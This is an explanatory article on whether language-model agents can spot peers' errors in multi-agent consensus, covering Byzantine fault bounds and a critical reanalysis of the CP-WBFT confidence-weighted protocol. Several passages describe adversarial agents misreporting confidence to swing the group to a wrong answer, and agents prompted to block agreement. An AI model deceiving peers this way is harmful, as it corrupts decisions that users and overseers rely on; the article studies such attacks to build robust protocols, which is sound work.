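# Error detection by language-model agents in multi-agent consensus

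## What does consensus need from an agent's ability to spot errors?

In multi-agent consensus, several language models receive the same problem, exchange messages about it and settle on a single answer. The group is meant to correct mistakes that a single model would make, either by outvoting them or through discussion. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the group's decision rule and partly on how well each member can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

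### Agents, networks and ways of deciding

A language model by itself turns text into text. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agent" for a model that also plans, can use tools and keeps a memory across interactions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent formally as four parts: a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of actions such as web search or running code, an internal memory, and a function that maps the history of actions and observations to the next action. Consensus experiments often use little of this. The agent gets a question and what its peers, the other agents in the group, have written, and returns an answer with or without reasons.

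The network determines which agents read each other's messages. In a complete graph, every agent receives messages from all the others, so seven agents need 21 two-way links. In a chain, each agent builds on what came before it, so the first agent has nothing to read and the last has the most. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found that 72% of the designs in them used full connection, mostly by convention. It also notes that a chain is prone to passing errors along and that a star has a single point of failure.

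It is less clear how much the network's shape matters. Kim and colleagues found that errors in the agents' working traces multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked in isolation and the system only pooled their outputs, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked them. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revise a stated probability after hearing from a peer, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that revise the same way. The standard measure of how well connected a graph is explained almost none of the variation in the populations' final beliefs, and populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims. These results could both hold if the network's shape matters less than whether anything in the network checks what agents pass on.

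The group also needs a way to reach a decision, such as voting, talking until enough members agree, or handing the transcript to a judge. Of the 97 designs in the survey that specified a resolution rule, 46% took a majority vote and 21% required the agents to converge on one answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared these two approaches with everything else held fixed, using three agents built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Under their consensus rules, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message, and discussion stops once more than half, two thirds or all of the agents agree, depending on the rule. Under their voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds and then choose among the proposals. Consensus did better on tests of knowledge (36.0% against 31.1% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions), while voting did far better on murder mysteries that require long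 reasoning (54.8% against 28.4%).

They suggest that this is because consensus has several agents check each statement, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning the better method depended on model size instead. Consensus generally did better with models above about 30 billion parameters, which could find and correct errors in competing arguments. Voting did better with 8-billion-parameter models, which tended to adopt whichever argument came first or dominated. Both explanations depend on the ability to spot errors, but comparing final accuracies cannot isolate that ability.

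### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists had a theory of agreement among unreliable machines long before language models. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) illustrate the problem with generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who can send any message to anyone. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

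Three generals cannot reach agreement if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But Lieutenant 1 would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had given the lieutenants different orders, so he must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants act differently. Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups by having each of the three generals stand in for up to a third of the group. They show that n agents can tolerate f arbitrary faults only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

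Seven agents are the minimum needed to tolerate two faults, since 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. One agent sends its answer to the other six. Each of those six forwards what it received to the other five, and each of those five forwards that report to the remaining four. This takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. At every level, the agents take the majority of what they have received.

- If the original sender is honest, four of the six receivers are honest too. When one of them relays the answer, any other honest receiver ends up with three true copies (its own and two from honest peers) against at most two false ones. It therefore gets every honest relay right, and the true value wins the final count by at least four to two.
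- If the sender is faulty, only one of the six receivers can be. The extra round of relaying makes all five honest receivers hold the same list of six values, so they compute the same majority, whatever it happens to be.

With one fewer honest agent, the three-to-two margin in the relay would become a two-to-two tie. To reach a full group decision, each of the seven agents takes a turn as sender, and all apply the same rule to the seven results.

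Many later protocols express the arithmetic through quorums. With seven agents, two of them faulty, a decision requires five signatures. Any two sets of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest and will not sign two conflicting decisions. The five honest agents can reach this quorum even if both faulty ones stay silent. With six agents, the group could wait for only four signatures, and two sets of four may share only the two faulty members, who could sign conflicting decisions.

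Lamport and colleagues prove the bound for messages whose content the sender fully controls, and show that it no longer applies if signatures cannot be forged and a missing message can be detected. In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) prove that the bound returns when messages may be late for an unknown length of time, in which case only trivial versions of the problem are solvable at n ≤ 3f. If faulty machines only crash, 2f + 1 machines are enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this lower figure for language models by treating their errors as crashes. But a crashed machine stops sending messages, whereas a mistaken model sends a plausible answer. Among 2f + 1 agents, a majority will still outvote f wrong answers, but this assumes that no more than f models are wrong at once, which the voting rule cannot guarantee.

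### Agreement is not truth

The classical guarantee applies to machines that compute correctly unless they are faulty. Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting assumes that "all the nonfaulty processors will produce the same output". They add that if a broken input device supplies a meaningless value, a solution can at most make every processor use the same meaningless value. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, noting that if one proposes a command that deletes the active backups, a consensus protocol will carry it out on every machine.

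The difficulty is also hard to see in the original story. A few traitors can swing a vote on whether to attack only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argue that neither choice could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a judgement call, but if seven agents divide over whether a sum comes to 42 or 48, at least one side is wrong.

Consensus involves three properties. Agreement means that no two correct agents decide differently. Liveness, which Civit and colleagues call termination, means that the group eventually decides. A group could satisfy both by always answering "7", so a third property, validity, specifies which decisions are acceptable. Civit and colleagues describe several versions. Under strong validity, if all correct agents propose the same value, the group may decide only that value. Suppose two of seven agents are adversarial, and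 the other five share a misconception and all propose 48 when the answer is 42. The protocol must then return 48. External validity is closer to what users want because it requires the decision to pass a test, such as a blockchain's rule against spending the same coin twice. Most questions that people ask language models have no such test available, so the group has to rely on the agents' own judgement. Consensus then needs agents that can spot errors, because, as He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, agents that obey every rule of the protocol may still endorse something wrong.

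Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language-model agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. They counted a consensus as valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had proposed it at the start. No number was the right one, so there was no error to detect. Yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without any Byzantine agent ended in valid consensus. Most of the rest were failures of liveness, meaning that the groups ran out of time. The models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), but the result suggests that not every failed consensus is a failure of judgement.

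A protocol can also correctly certify a decision that only a minority of honest agents favoured. In a case from *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), eight honest agents split five to three in favour of calling the evidence for a claim insufficient. Two Byzantine agents joined the three, which tied the vote at five each. The tie-break rule favoured their side, and the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

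"Byzantine" covers two kinds of agent. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call an agent faulty if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers through error or limited ability, and adversarial if it departs from the protocol, for example by telling different peers different things. Other agents cannot distinguish the two from outside, but the remedies differ. The relay rounds above defend against an agent that contradicts itself, but not against one that sends the same honest mistake to everyone. A faulty agent may, however, correct itself after reading a good argument. How to interpret the claim by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, that language-model agents exceed the classical bound therefore depends on the kind of fault.

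### Four abilities

"Spotting errors" covers several different things an agent might do. Suppose a peer sends a six-line solution with a mistake in the third line and a final answer of 48, when the right answer is 42.

An agent must judge whether its own answer is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) treats judging, including judging one's own answer, as distinct from answering. It records whether a model can solve each question and whether it correctly marks another model's answer, then measures how closely the two are related.

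A simple way for an agent to judge a peer's answer is to compare it with its own. If the peer answers 48 and the correct answer is 42, this works when the agent also got 42 but fails when it made the same mistake as the peer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) provides evidence of this weakness. A model had to choose between two revisions of a flawed response, one of which was written with the help of user feedback. It preferred the better-informed revision 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the flaw unaided, and 72.2% when it could not. Judging a peer's work may be similar to judging one's own when the reasoning is visible. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models accepted their own answers about as often as they accepted answers when acting as an outside judge who could read the reasoning, though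 this does not show that either kind of judgement was accurate.

**Locating the error.** An agent can know that 48 is wrong without knowing that the error is in the third line. Agents that only vote don't need to locate the error, but an agent trying to change a peer's mind in a debate probably does, since "your answer is wrong" gives the peer nothing to check.

**Acting on the judgement.** The agent must then keep 42, say why 48 is wrong, or vote accordingly. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) finds that a model's judgement can remain readable in its internal activations even when its stated verdict has changed, at least for yes-or-no judgements in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. A wrong verdict may therefore come from a wrong judgement or from a sound one that the model failed to express, and group outcomes rarely show which. When Kaesberg and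 colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, because agents often approved everything. The agents may have missed the wrong answers, or noticed them and approved them anyway.

### Measuring detection

Take an agent that reads 1,000 answers from peers and flags those it believes to be wrong. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged as wrong | Accepted | Total |
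|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Answer is right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the agent flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags: 180 of 900, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are deserved: 90 of 270, or 33%. (Here a wrong answer is the "positive" case. Some studies count right answers as positive, which changes precision and recall, so the convention is worth checking.)

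Many detectors give a score rather than a flag, and the user chooses the threshold. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the detector only flags answers or leaves them unflagged, its AUROC from the counts above is 0.85.

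An agent can detect errors with 90% recall and an AUROC of 0.85 and still reduce the number of correct answers if errors are rare. Suppose its peers give 1,000 answers to yes-or-no questions, 900 of them correct, and the agent reverses every answer it flags. With a false alarm rate of 20%, it corrects 90 wrong answers but spoils 180 correct ones, leaving 810 correct, whereas accepting every answer would have left 900. If half the peer answers were wrong, the same recall and false alarm rate would raise the number of correct answers from 500 to 850. Reversal breaks even when about 18% of peer answers are wrong. AUROC is 0.85 in both examples because it does not depend on how common errors are, so a designer cannot use it alone to determine whether a detector will help.

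An agent can respond to a flag less drastically than by reversing the answer. If a flag only prompts the agent to solve the problem again, the damage depends on how often the second attempt abandons a right answer. If the agent ignores flagged answers, the 730 that remain are almost 99% right, but it also discards 180 right answers that a protocol may need to reach a quorum. Suppose all seven agents in a group are right and each needs four peers' answers besides its own to reach a quorum of five. With independent false alarms at a rate of 20%, an agent will fail to find a quorum about one time in ten.

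## Do language-model agents resist wrong peers better than conventional agents?

Zheng and colleagues claim that language-model agents resist wrong peers much better than conventional agents do. In their experiments, groups of seven often gave the right answer even when six members were Byzantine, whereas the classical bound allows only two. They credit the models' "reflective and discriminative capabilities", meaning that an agent can assess its own answer and tell when a peer's is wrong. They compare the two kinds of agent in a pilot experiment and present a consensus protocol that relies on the agents' confidence. They released the study in November 2025, and the artificial intelligence conference AAAI published it in March 2026.

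### The pilot

Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in several ways, including a chain, a star, a tree and a complete graph. The honest agents ran GPT-4o-mini, and the "malicious" ones ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Each group had between one and six malicious agents, and the main results come from groups with six.

The agents answered ten questions from each of two datasets, GSM8K and XSTest. GSM8K contains school-level math word problems. XSTest checks whether models are too cautious, mostly by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The researchers picked questions that strong models tend to answer well and weak models badly.

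The conventional agents used no language model. The researchers supplied these agents' answers. The reported accuracies imply that honest agents were always right, malicious agents were always wrong, and no agent changed its answer.

Zheng and colleagues report three figures for each group. Initial accuracy is the share of all the agents' answers that are right before they exchange messages, and final accuracy is the share afterwards. Round-level accuracy is the share of questions on which the group's answer is right, since each question takes up one round. These are some of the results for language-model groups with one honest agent and six malicious ones:

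| Network | GSM8K: initial → final | GSM8K: group answer right | XSTest: initial → final | XSTest: group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 62.9% → 81.4% | 90% | 27.1% → 74.3% | 80% |
| Star, honest agent in the centre | 64.3% → 87.1% | 90% | 34.3% → 94.3% | 90% |
| Star, malicious agent in the centre | 71.4% → 74.3% | 80% | 22.9% → 34.3% | 10% |
| Chain | 62.9% → 68.6% | 70% | 22.9% → 45.7% | 20% |

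The conventional groups started and finished at 71.4% with two malicious agents, or at 57.1% with three in the complete graph. The group's answer was always right in both cases, and always wrong with more malicious agents than that. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tolerate two to three times as many malicious peers as conventional agents do.

### How many malicious agents were wrong?

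Initial accuracy on GSM8K in the complete graph was 62.86%, or 44 of the 70 answers that seven agents gave to ten questions. The one honest agent gave at most ten of those correct answers, so the malicious agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right before any agent had read a peer's work. In the star with a malicious centre, the same calculation gives at least 40 out of 60.

The "malicious" GPT-3.5-turbo agents are better described as weak. The appendix lists a single prompt for each dataset, and the one for GSM8K contains instructions to solve the problem step by step and give a clear answer, but none to mislead anyone. The researchers called GPT-3.5-turbo malicious only because they expected it to make more mistakes. These agents were at most faulty, not adversarial, and on GSM8K they usually answered correctly.

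This undermines the comparison with conventional agents, because a malicious conventional agent was wrong every time. It is fairer to compare groups that began with similar numbers of wrong answers. In the complete graph, the language-model groups began with an average of 2.6 wrong answers per question over ten questions and reached the right group answer 90% of the time. The conventional groups began with three wrong answers per question and were right 100% of the time. In the star with a weak centre, both kinds of group began with an average of two wrong answers per question, and the language-model groups were right 80% of the time, compared with 100% for the conventional groups.

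The language-model groups' lower accuracy may simply reflect how their errors were distributed, so it doesn't show that conventional agents are better. The researchers gave every conventional group the same number of wrong answers on every question, so the right side always had a majority. Language models tend to fail together on the harder questions. Twenty wrong answers spread evenly over ten questions leave a five-to-two majority for the right answer on each, but if five agents fail on each of four hard questions, the majority is wrong on all four. Still, on GSM8K the pilot provides no evidence that language-model groups withstand more wrong answers than a simple majority vote does.

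Final accuracy rose from 44 right answers to 57 in the complete graph, whereas conventional agents with fixed answers could not have improved. The language-model agents may have improved by recognising a peer's answer as better than their own, by working through the problem again and avoiding a slip, or by copying whatever most of their peers said. Since most initial answers were right, copying the majority would have raised accuracy without any agent detecting an error. The 44 right answers were enough to give the correct side at least four votes on nine of the ten questions, so voting alone would have produced a group accuracy of 90%.

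Zheng and colleagues say that the agents showed "stronger skepticism" towards wrong messages, but they did not measure it. To do so, they would have needed to record each answer an agent read, whether it was right, and whether the agent accepted it. They could then have calculated the agent's recall and false alarm rate. The study reports only totals before and after the exchange. A net gain of 13 right answers could mean 13 beneficial revisions and no harmful ones, or 30 beneficial revisions and 17 harmful ones, which would suggest very different abilities to tell right answers from wrong ones.

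The XSTest results are better evidence for their view. In the complete graph, only 19 of the 70 initial answers were right, so at most four questions can have started with a majority of right answers. By the end, 52 of the individual answers were right, and the group's answer was right on eight questions. The group therefore moved away from a wrong majority on at least four questions, which neither voting nor copying the majority can explain.

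The pilot's result could still have an explanation other than spotting errors. All ten XSTest questions in the pilot were harmless, so the right response was to answer each one, and the scoring software counted refusal as one sign of a bad response. If GPT-3.5-turbo refused a question, read a peer's helpful answer and then gave one itself, the change would have scored as a correction. An agent that became more willing to answer anything after seeing a peer do so would score equally well. A few dangerous questions, where refusing is right, would have separated these explanations.

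The results from the two star networks suggest the same conclusion. On XSTest, 94.3% of final answers were right when the honest agent was in the centre, compared with 34.3% when a weak agent was there. With the weak agent in the centre, the group's answer was right on only one question in ten. Outer agents would produce a similar contrast if they simply deferred to the one peer they could see. If they could reliably tell good answers from bad, the centre's errors should have done less damage, although they would still have had no correct answer to adopt.

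Exchanging answers helped on average in the pilot, with final accuracy higher than initial accuracy in all seven network arrangements on both datasets. It is less clear that the exchange helped the best agent, GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers chose questions that strong models usually get right and don't report how often it was right on its own. If it solved nine of the ten GSM8K questions alone, consulting the six weaker agents in the complete graph did not improve its accuracy.

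### A protocol that follows confidence

The pilot led Zheng and colleagues to design CP-WBFT ("confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance"), a protocol based on agents' judgement of their own answers. Each agent gives its answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Agents may switch to a more confident neighbour's answer, and the group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. They tested two sources for the score.

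With prompted confidence, the agent states a confidence score alongside its answer. The prompt describes five score bands. For mathematics, a score below 0.2 means the agent is very uncertain, and a score above 0.8 means it is certain and has verified the solution.

Under the XSTest prompt, the agent instead rates whether it *should* give a helpful answer to the question, from "definitely NOT" near 0 to "definitely" near 1. A weak agent could give a poor reply to a harmless question and still correctly report 1, because the question deserves an answer. The protocol would then treat that 1 as confidence in the poor reply.

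**A hidden-state probe.** The second source ignores what the agent says about itself and uses its internal activations. As a model writes an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. For the models in this test, Meta's LLaMA 3 and LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The probe turns these lists into a confidence score as follows:

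1. It averages the lists from one layer over all tokens in the answer: h = (1/T) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T), where T is the number of tokens.
2. Principal component analysis compresses the 4,096 numbers into 256 combinations that retain as much of the variation between answers as possible. The researchers then put these on a common scale.
3. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 256 numbers by a learned weight, adds them up with a constant b, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1: C = σ(w · z + b), where z is the compressed list and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a total of −5.3 gives about 0.005.

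The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using answers they had labelled right or wrong. On GSM8K answers outside the training set, the probes classified 85.3% correctly for LLaMA 3.1 and 84.3% for LLaMA 3, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91. On XSTest, their accuracy was 95.2% and 92.9%. Averaging over the whole answer greatly improved the LLaMA 3 probe's accuracy on GSM8K. A probe on the answer's last token reached 73.0%, and one on the question's last token only 61.7%.

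These figures are probably a little optimistic. Zheng and colleagues tried many layers and reported those with the highest test accuracy, and according to the appendix, they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training. But these choices alone are unlikely to produce an AUROC above 0.9. The results are good evidence that a probe can predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct, at least for these tasks. The pilot assumed this kind of ability without measuring it. However, the probe is a classifier with access to the agent's internals, so its accuracy doesn't show that the agent would use the same information when a peer disagrees.

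### One round with seven agents

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, published version) illustrates the protocol with a carnival question. David pays $30 for a bracelet that covers all nine rides. Dasha buys tickets at $2 each and needs two per ride. How much does David save? Dasha pays 9 × 2 × $2 = $36, so David saves $6.

The honest agent runs LLaMA 3.1 and answers 6, with a probe confidence of 0.656. The other six run LLaMA 3 and all answer 18, each with a confidence of 0.005. In an ordinary vote, 18 would win by six to one.

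In a complete graph, each of the six agents compares its confidence with its neighbours'. The honest agent's confidence of 0.656 is higher than the others' 0.005, so all six adopt its correct answer, 6. The honest agent keeps that answer because none of its neighbours is more confident.

The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. Even if no agent had switched, the answer 18 would have averaged (6 × 0.005)/6 = 0.005 across its six supporters, and the answer 6 would have averaged 0.656/1 = 0.656 with its one supporter, so the protocol would still have returned 6. The number of supporters matters only if two averages are equal.

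This last rule averages the confidences behind each answer, whereas a confidence-weighted vote adds them up. In another of the published version's examples, two agents answer 1 with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers 2 with a confidence of 0.80. Adding favours 1, by 1.00 to 0.80, but averaging favours 2, by 0.80 to 0.50. Under averaging, a single confident agent can therefore override any number of less confident ones, which is useful when the confident agent is right.

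Relying on confidence also makes the protocol easy to attack. Suppose one of the six wrong agents in the carnival example lies and attaches a confidence of 0.70 to its answer of 18. If every agent follows its most confident neighbour, the agent with the correct answer, 6, switches to 18, the other five adopt or keep 18, and the group returns 18. Lee and colleagues point out that the protocol implicitly assumes that Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly, and in their tests it did badly against an agent that always claimed a confidence of 1. A hidden-state probe avoids the problem only if a trusted party can read every agent's activations, since an adversary that ran its own probe could report any number.

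### What the protocol achieved

Zheng and colleagues again used seven agents, six of them weak. The prompted version used the same questions and OpenAI models as the pilot. The table gives initial and final accuracy, with round-level accuracy in brackets. The probe's results were identical on GSM8K and XSTest.

| Network | Prompted confidence, GSM8K | Prompted confidence, XSTest | Hidden-state probe, either dataset |
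|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70.0% → 90.0% (90%) | 25.7% → 30.0% (30%) | 14.3% → 100% (100%) |
| Star, honest centre | 61.4% → 100% (100%) | 21.4% → 42.9% (30%) | 14.3% → 100% (100%) |
| Random graph | 64.3% → 91.4% (100%) | 24.3% → 22.9% (30%) | 14.3% → 57.1% (100%) |
| Layered graph | 65.7% → 78.6% (90%) | 30.0% → 35.7% (30%) | 14.3% → 57.1% (100%) |
| Tree | 58.6% → 72.9% (100%) | 20.0% → 8.6% (20%) | 14.3% → 57.1% (100%) |
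| Chain | 70.0% → 81.4% (100%) | 31.4% → 31.4% (40%) | 14.3% → 42.9% (100%) |
| Star, weak centre | 67.1% → 68.6% (90%) | 17.1% → 4.3% (20%) | 14.3% → 28.6% (100%) |

Prompted confidence raised individual accuracy on GSM8K in every network, and the group's answer was right at least as often as in the pilot. In the tree and the chain, the group's answer was right on all ten questions, compared with seven in the pilot. Most of the initial answers were again correct, so this test also had a correct majority.

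On XSTest, prompted confidence lowered accuracy in three networks: the random graph, the tree and the star with a weak centre. In that star, the number of right answers fell from 12 out of 70 to 3. Groups also did much worse in some networks than in the pilot, where the same models had only exchanged answers. The number of questions the group got right fell from eight to three in the complete graph, and from nine to three in both the layered graph and the star with an honest centre. Stated confidence did not capture whatever led the pilot's agents to the right answers. The wording of the XSTest prompt, which is about the question rather than the answer, may be part of the reason.

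Prompted confidence lowered accuracy in more than one set of runs. With 14 weak agents out of 15, accuracy fell on XSTest in the random graph (24.0% to 18.7%) and the tree (22.0% to 19.3%), and on GSM8K in the tree (62.0% to 60.7%). With seven agents on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it fell by 2.9 percentage points in the random graph and 1.4 in the chain. With ten questions per condition, these changes may be noise, but they give little reason to expect a reliable gain.

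### Right in every round, wrong in most agents

The probe's column looks contradictory because, in the star with a weak centre, the group answered every question correctly although only 28.57% of the agents ended up with the right answer.

The carnival example shows how this happens. The honest agent is now at the edge of the star, so only the central agent can read its answer. The central agent reads that answer, 6, with its confidence of 0.656, and switches to it. The other five agents can read only the central agent's original message, an 18 with a confidence of 0.005, so they have no reason to change. Two of the seven agents (28.57%) now hold the right answer. But the final step compares average confidences across the whole group, and 6 still has a higher average than 18.

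The other final accuracies can also be calculated by counting the honest agent and its direct neighbours, then dividing by seven. An honest agent in the middle of a chain has two neighbours, so three of the seven agents are right, or 42.86%. With three neighbours, accuracy is 57.14%. In a complete graph, the honest agent has six neighbours, so everyone is right. Final accuracy here measures how many agents can read the honest agent's message and depends little on how well they judge it.

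Round-level accuracy measures whether the final selection is correct, but Lee and colleagues use the same name for the share of questions on which a majority of agents is right. By their definition, the star with a weak centre would score 0%, since five of its seven agents still hold the wrong answer. It scores 100% only because a central step outside the network compares every answer and its confidence, which agents on the edge of a star can't do themselves.

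### A test with two models and ten questions

The probe's initial accuracy is 14.29%, or ten right answers out of 70, in every row because of how Zheng and colleagues designed the probe. They selected a new set of questions on which LLaMA 3.1 was right and LLaMA 3 was wrong, and they ran the models locally with a fixed random seed so that each would make the same mistakes every time.

The six weak agents in the carnival example are therefore close to six copies of a single agent, with the same answer and the same confidence. Because the protocol averages confidence, the copies together have no more influence than one agent would. The outcome of each round depends on whether LLaMA 3.1 is more confident in a right answer than LLaMA 3 is in a wrong one. Adding more copies of LLaMA 3 doesn't change that comparison, and the group's answer was again right every time with 14 weak agents out of 15.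 These results are weak evidence of how many faults the protocol can tolerate if the agents fail in different ways.

The researchers picked only questions on which LLaMA 3 was the "Byzantine" model, so the results also can't show whether the probes recognised right answers or just favoured LLaMA 3.1. A rule that always trusted LLaMA 3.1 would have scored 100% on every dataset, as would a probe that gave it higher scores for some reason unrelated to correctness. Ruling this out would require questions that LLaMA 3 got right and LLaMA 3.1 got wrong. These cannot have been hard to find, because the probes' published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the two models' shares of right answers on GSM8K differed by less than three percentage points.

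The CommonsenseQA results are another reason for caution. The probes were much weaker there, with an AUROC of 0.67 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.71 for LLaMA 3, yet the group answered all ten questions correctly in every network. A score that ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of doing so on ten independent questions in a row (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). This comparison is rough because AUROC describes answers from one model, while the protocol compares two models. But it suggests that the ten questions were unusually favourable, or that something besides correctness separated the models' scores.

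The comparison between prompted confidence and the probe has similar problems, since the two versions used different models and questions. The probe started from six agents that were always wrong, while prompted confidence on GSM8K started from six that were mostly right. The probe therefore had more room to improve the results, which partly explains its larger improvement.

The protocol's results show only that a right answer held by one agent can prevail over a large wrong majority if a score separates the two and every agent reports its score honestly. Classical voting cannot do this because it counts every vote equally. How often the protocol would work in practice depends on how well the score performs on questions nobody selected in advance.

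### The classical bound and a closer comparison

Zheng and colleagues present six Byzantine agents out of seven as far beyond the classical limit, but their conventional agents also exceeded it, withstanding three malicious agents out of seven in the complete graph. Those agents had no special resilience and succeeded because four right answers outnumbered three wrong ones. The classical limit is stricter than a simple majority because it covers agents that tell different peers different things, and none of the supplied answers differed between peers.

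Anand and Pappas (2026) explain in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that the bound means some adversary can prevent agreement beyond a certain number of faults, not that every group of faulty agents will. A group that reaches agreement despite six weak peers who are often right therefore doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns the worst possible six.

The classical problem is also nearly trivial when six of seven agents are Byzantine, because the one correct agent has no other correct agent to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues measured whether a group returns the right answer to a question, which is often what users care about but isn't what the bound describes.

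Anand and Pappas also ran a closer comparison, in which language-model agents faced the same number of Byzantine peers with and without help from a conventional rule. Fifteen honest agents, running a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50. The Byzantine agents ran the same model but were told to stop the honest agents from agreeing by pulling some towards low numbers and others towards high ones.

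The conventional rule is a filter that removes the B lowest and B highest proposals, where B is the number of Byzantine agents, before each honest agent reads the rest and makes its next proposal. With two Byzantine agents and the paper's standard randomness setting, the unaided agents reached agreement in one of ten runs, and agents with the filter reached it in all ten. With six Byzantine agents, the group had 21 members, two more than the 19 that the classical bound requires. The unaided agents still never reached agreement in ten runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists for a group of this size, but a prompted language model doesn't necessarily behave like that algorithm.

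The filter doesn't need an exact count of the Byzantine agents either. Anand and Pappas set it to remove six proposals from each end in a group where every agent was honest, and agreement rose from six runs in ten to all ten. The filter made less difference in a network that wasn't a complete graph, where agents without it already agreed in most runs with up to four Byzantine peers.

These results weaken the idea that language-model agents cope with bad peers better simply because they can reason about messages. The agents could see who had proposed each number, but they did worse than when a sorting rule discarded the extreme values for them. However, the model was small, and as in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, there was no correct number, so the results don't show whether agents can spot mistakes.

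The filter works partly because these adversaries made extreme proposals. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary whose proposals stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. An agent that distrusts its peers will also resist correct ones. Dhayalkar found that language models sometimes move away from a peer's stated probability, which an agent that averages opinions never does, but this helps only when the peer is wrong.

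## How can an agent's judgement of an answer be elicited?

CP-WBFT, the protocol of Zheng and colleagues, measured an agent's judgement in two ways, with a number that the agent stated and with a hidden-state probe. At least six other measures exist, and they often disagree. Each measures self-reflection when applied to an agent's own answer. Most can also give a receiver-side score, which the receiving agent computes for a peer's answer instead of trusting what the peer reports.

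| Method | What it asks or measures | Access needed | Cost | Works on a peer's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "How likely is this answer to be right, from 0 to 100?" | Text only | One call, often the same one that gives the answer | Yes |
| P(True) | The probability of the word "true" when the model judges an answer | Token probabilities | One extra call | Yes |
| Token probability | How probable the model finds the words of the answer | Token probabilities | Nothing extra for its own answer | Partly: it measures whether the receiver would have written the same words |
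| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives the same answer again | Text only | Five to 50 calls | Only by comparing the peer's answer with the receiver's own samples |
| Verification prompt | "Is this solution correct?", usually with reasoning first | Text only | One long call | Yes |
| Side-by-side comparison | "Which of these two answers is better?" | Text only | Two calls, to try both orders | Yes |
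| Step-by-step critique | Which step contains the first error | Text, including the working | One long call | Only if the peer shows its working |
| Hidden-state probe | A classifier's reading of the model's activations | The model's internals and labelled answers | Training, then almost nothing | With the receiver's activations, not the peer's |

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers the agent scores at 80% are correct. Discrimination, a separate property measured by AUROC, is how reliably right answers score higher than wrong ones.

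Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right and states 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score doesn't separate the 200 wrong answers from the right ones. A second agent also gets 800 right, but states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, yet its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 97% would catch every error.

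The first agent does better on both of the usual measures of calibration, where lower scores are better. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. It is 0 for the first agent and 0.18 for the second. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.18 for the second.

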